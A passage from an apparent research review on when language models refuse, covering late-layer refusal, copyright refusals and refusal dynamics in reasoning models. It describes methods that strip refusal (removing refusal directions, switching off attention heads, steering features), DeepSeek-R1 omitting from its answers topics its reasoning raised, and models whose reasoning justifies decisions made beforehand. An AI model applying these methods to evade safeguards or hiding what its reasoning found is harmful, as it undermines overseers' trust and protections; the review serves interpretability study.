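Late layers also matter in models that answer questions about images. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that suppressing refusal in late layers reduced refusals much more than suppressing it in early layers, and could recover answers based on the image. The study concludes that safety training seems to control whether the model expresses visual information it already has, which fits the idea that a late refusal can override an available answer. However, the early interventions could also have had less effect because they left more layers in which the model could rebuild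 the refusal.

### Refusing to recite copyrighted text

Requests for copyrighted text test this most directly, because the model may have memorised the passage word for word and also learned to refuse to reproduce it. Most studies examine only the model's reply. *SHIELD* (2024), for example, measures how often models refuse and how much of their output overlaps with the original, for both copyrighted and freely available texts.

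A model that reproduces little of a book may be refusing to recite it or may not have memorised it. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) therefore also tests books in the public domain. If a model recites those but not the copyrighted ones, it is probably withholding the copyrighted text. This evidence is indirect, since the model may have memorised the two groups to different degrees.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, using a sparse dictionary method that learns features for two models at once and shows which features only one of them has. They found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

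Suppressing the feature made the model attempt text it would otherwise decline to write, but it usually invented the text instead of reciting the original. If the model had already retrieved a complete passage and the refusal had only overridden it, removing the refusal should have revealed the passage more often. This is only weak evidence against hidden passages, because suppression also made the output much less coherent and the model may never have memorised the works. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their dictionary on the models' middle layers, so they couldn't follow either the passage or the refusal from layer to layer.

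A language model also doesn't need to retrieve a whole passage before it begins to recite, because each token it writes helps it recall the next. A model that refuses at the first token may therefore have retrieved only the passage's opening word, and perhaps some information about what follows, leaving the rest in the weights.

No study appears to have traced both a memorised passage and the refusal to recite it through the layers of the same model, so there is no direct evidence that memorised text can preempt a refusal. The OLMo models would suit such an experiment because their training data is public. Researchers could choose copyrighted and public-domain passages that the base model reproduces equally well, then ask the chat model to recite both. At the final position of the prompt, they would measure each layer's scores for the passage's first word and for the word that opens a refusal.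 They could then test whether the memorised text preempts the refusal by removing the early signal for the passage's first word.

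## Models that reason before they answer

Most experiments on refusal examine the forward pass that produces the first token of a reply. Reasoning models run hundreds or thousands of forward passes before they answer, because they first write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through the request. They end it with a marker and then write the answer.

Within one forward pass, a refusal signal can't depend on a fact that first appears at a higher layer. But once the model writes the fact in its reasoning, a refusal signal at any layer of the next pass can depend on it. The model can also leave the fact out of an answer it writes much later. It can therefore retrieve a fact at an earlier token than the one where it refuses, even if refusal forms at a lower layer than retrieval in every pass.

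### Recall through writing

Reasoning also changes which facts a model can recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,000 factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. Most of the questions needed no intermediate steps, yet reasoning made the models more likely to give the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. In some cases it nearly doubled the share of questions they could answer.

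Part of the gain comes from the extra passes alone. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% on one set of questions and 45.7% on the other. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% and 55.4%. Writing down related facts helped further. The researchers collected the facts the model had written, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the gain.

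A fact that no probe can find at the end of the prompt may therefore become available after a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and a model that refuses immediately may never retrieve it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't reason as well as they could on recall questions by default, and that training improves their recall.

### When the reasoning settles the outcome

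In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether a model decides to refuse before or during its reasoning. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, and five answers after each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of all 25 scores for request $i$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ that of the five scores that follow chain $j$. If the reasoning determines the outcome, $\sigma_{ij}$ should be much smaller than $\sigma_i$.

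Three of the four models are distilled, meaning developers trained them to imitate text written by a larger model. Two of these imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Average $\sigma_i$ | Average $\sigma_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

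Some of this drop would occur even if the reasoning made no difference. For example, if one answer in 25 complies fully and the rest refuse, $\sigma_i$ is 0.20, but the average $\sigma_{ij}$ is only 0.08. This could explain much of the drop in the first three models, though not in GPT-OSS-20B. Individual requests give clearer evidence that the reasoning matters. For one request to the distilled Llama, two of the five chains led to compliance in all ten further answers, and the other three led to refusal in all ten. Every run begins with the same prompt and therefore the same vectors, so only the text the model wrote can explain the difference.

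Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected 32 such requests for each of two models and resampled the rest of the run after every sentence. In the distilled Llama, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. Opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes, and the same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its function, but the Llama and GPT-OSS models also differ in size and safety training.

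*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also found that GPT-OSS-20B can switch between answering and refusing, in either direction, during its reasoning. The samples were very small, at seven and ten requests. The paper contrasts this with Llama-3.1-8B's early commitment to refusal, but that commitment happens at a certain layer within one pass, whereas GPT-OSS-20B's decision changes over many tokens. A model could commit early in each pass and still reach a different decision once the text has changed.

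A model may make a decision before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead to it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied decisions about whether to call an external tool in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026). They could sometimes use a probe to detect the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. Models may also make some refusal decisions before they write their reasoning, particularly for requests they refuse regardless of what they write.

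### Refusal directions from the prompt and from the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed two refusal directions for each model. They computed the prompt direction from vectors averaged over the chat markers at the end of the prompt, and the reasoning direction from vectors averaged over the whole chain of thought. To test each direction's causal effect, they removed one at a time on 487 held-out requests. The table gives the share of requests with an average compliance score below 0.4, which they counted as refusal.

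| Model | No removal | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Both directions affect refusal in all four models, but one is clearly stronger only in the distilled Llama. On 24 requests that every model normally refuses, the reasoning direction again had a much larger effect in the distilled Llama, while the prompt direction had a slightly larger effect in the other three. These experiments compare how well the directions control refusal and don't test which one predicts it better.

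The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, so they aren't one signal that persists from the prompt into the reasoning. The reasoning direction may partly reflect vocabulary, since a chain of thought that ends in refusal probably mentions laws and harm more often. Removing the reasoning direction usually lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30% of their original value. Refusal is therefore harder to separate from other abilities in these models than in ordinary chat models.

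The chain of thought can also sustain a refusal by itself. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that both the distilled Llama's activations and its chain of thought carry refusal, and that the chain of thought can partly rebuild a refusal signal that an intervention has weakened. They tested only this model.

### The refusal cliff

A model can show a strong refusal signal while reasoning and still answer a harmful request. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's last-layer vectors and applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models that often answered harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the markers that close the reasoning. Before the drop, it was about as high as in safer models, including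 a Phi model and Qwen3-Thinking, which showed little or no drop.

To find attention heads that cause the drop, Yin and colleagues applied the probe to what each head adds at the closing markers:

$$s_j = w^\top o_j + b$$

Here $o_j$ is the contribution of head $j$, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Switching off 3% of heads reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%. For comparison, the two distilled DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to about 32% of requests in one of the test sets before any change. Switching off 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. These heads therefore help suppress refusal, although switching them off could also affect other parts of the run.

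The meaning of the high score during the reasoning is less certain. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary ones that it answered, so the probe may detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in the distilled Llama, which also has the cliff, the first sentence often settled the outcome. If that holds for the requests in the cliff experiment, a high score late in the reasoning can't mean that the model still intends to refuse. The drop might then show where an outcome settled earlier becomes visible.

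A medical model can also detect danger without refusing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated the model's internal state into words and found a safety concern while the model was reading 11 of 14 requests it later refused, but none of 20 harmless ones. The intention to refuse mostly appeared only once the model began to write. For some unsafe requests that the model answered, the safety concern appeared without any intention to refuse.

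*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model had similar refusal signals while reading the prompt, but the reasoning models' signal fell sharply at the first generated token, where the reasoning starts. The gap between the reasoning and chat models widened in all three pairs, by 20% to 189% of the signal's average size.

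Both drops may be real, since the refusal score in the cliff experiment rises during the reasoning and could be recovering from an earlier fall. Yang, Yu and colleagues also used a different measure, averaging over all layers and using directions taken from the chat models. In the distilled Llama, the signal also fell at the first token on harmless requests, so part of the fall may come from starting to reason, whatever the request.

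How the reasoning begins affects the outcome. Starting it with the word "Safety" reduced harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the distilled Qwen model. However, the added word also introduces the topic of safety, so this doesn't prove that the natural drop causes the harmful answers.

### Sensitive terms in the reasoning but not in the answer

Readable reasoning can reveal withholding that otherwise takes a probe to detect. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored at least one article, and on 20 other topics for comparison. For each topic they calculated

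$$\text{relevance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank reply for 12 topics. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none, which is a relevance of zero. Neither happened with the comparison topics.

The order across tokens is clear, because the sensitive terms appear in the chain of thought and the answer then omits them. But the terms were already in the question, so the model could have copied them without recalling anything. To look for other omissions, Qiu and colleagues gave each chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and compared its answer with R1's. Words such as "data", "fact" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's answers. This suggests that R1 left out some of what its reasoning supported, although V3 may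 have added knowledge or phrasing of its own.

Some of the omissions may come from outside the model. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service and don't know whether it filters or changes anything between the reasoning and the answer. The audit is therefore good evidence that the system as a whole withholds information, but weaker evidence of a refusal mechanism inside the model.

### Prompts on which models skip the reasoning

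Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. On most of the politically sensitive prompts, the models ended their reasoning without writing any.

| Model | Skipped: sensitive | Skipped: harmful | Skipped: harmless | Refused: sensitive | Refused and skipped: sensitive |
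|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 59.8% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 75.3% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 74.8% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% |

When the models refused sensitive prompts, they nearly always did so without reasoning. On a further 33 to 44% of these prompts, they skipped the reasoning but gave a reply with no refusal phrase, and those replies often followed the Chinese government's position. On harmful prompts, they usually reasoned before refusing. One model can therefore refuse either with or without reasoning first, and when it skips the reasoning, it refuses much as an ordinary chat model does.

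When a model skips its reasoning, its output doesn't show whether it retrieved the relevant facts. In a few examples, Cyberey and Evans restored the reasoning, and the model then discussed facts it had withheld, so it must have learned them. Probes of its hidden states, like those used on ordinary chat models, could test whether it also retrieves these facts when it skips the reasoning.

### Order across layers

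Most of these results concern the order of events across tokens. The resampling experiments locate the sentence that determines an outcome, the cliff is a drop between neighbouring tokens, and the DeepSeek audit compares two stretches of text. None of them shows the layer at which a model retrieves a fact or forms a refusal.

The removals by Yamaguchi and colleagues worked best with prompt directions from relative depths of 0.47 to 0.63 and reasoning directions from 0.64 to 0.79. As in ordinary chat models, refusal may form in a different layer from the one that supplies the most effective direction. Yin and colleagues found that the cliff is larger in deeper layers, but this doesn't show where the drop begins.

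Yang, Yu and colleagues come closest to a layer-by-layer account of the first token. They applied the logit lens to runs that ended in refusal and runs that ended in a harmful answer. In both groups, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the ranking in the deep layers, while words such as "Sorry" fell. At the last layer, "Okay" and "Alright" together had almost all the probability. A low score for "Sorry" at this position suggests that an ordinary chat model will answer, but in these reasoning models it mostly shows that they are about to start reasoning, and they may still refuse.
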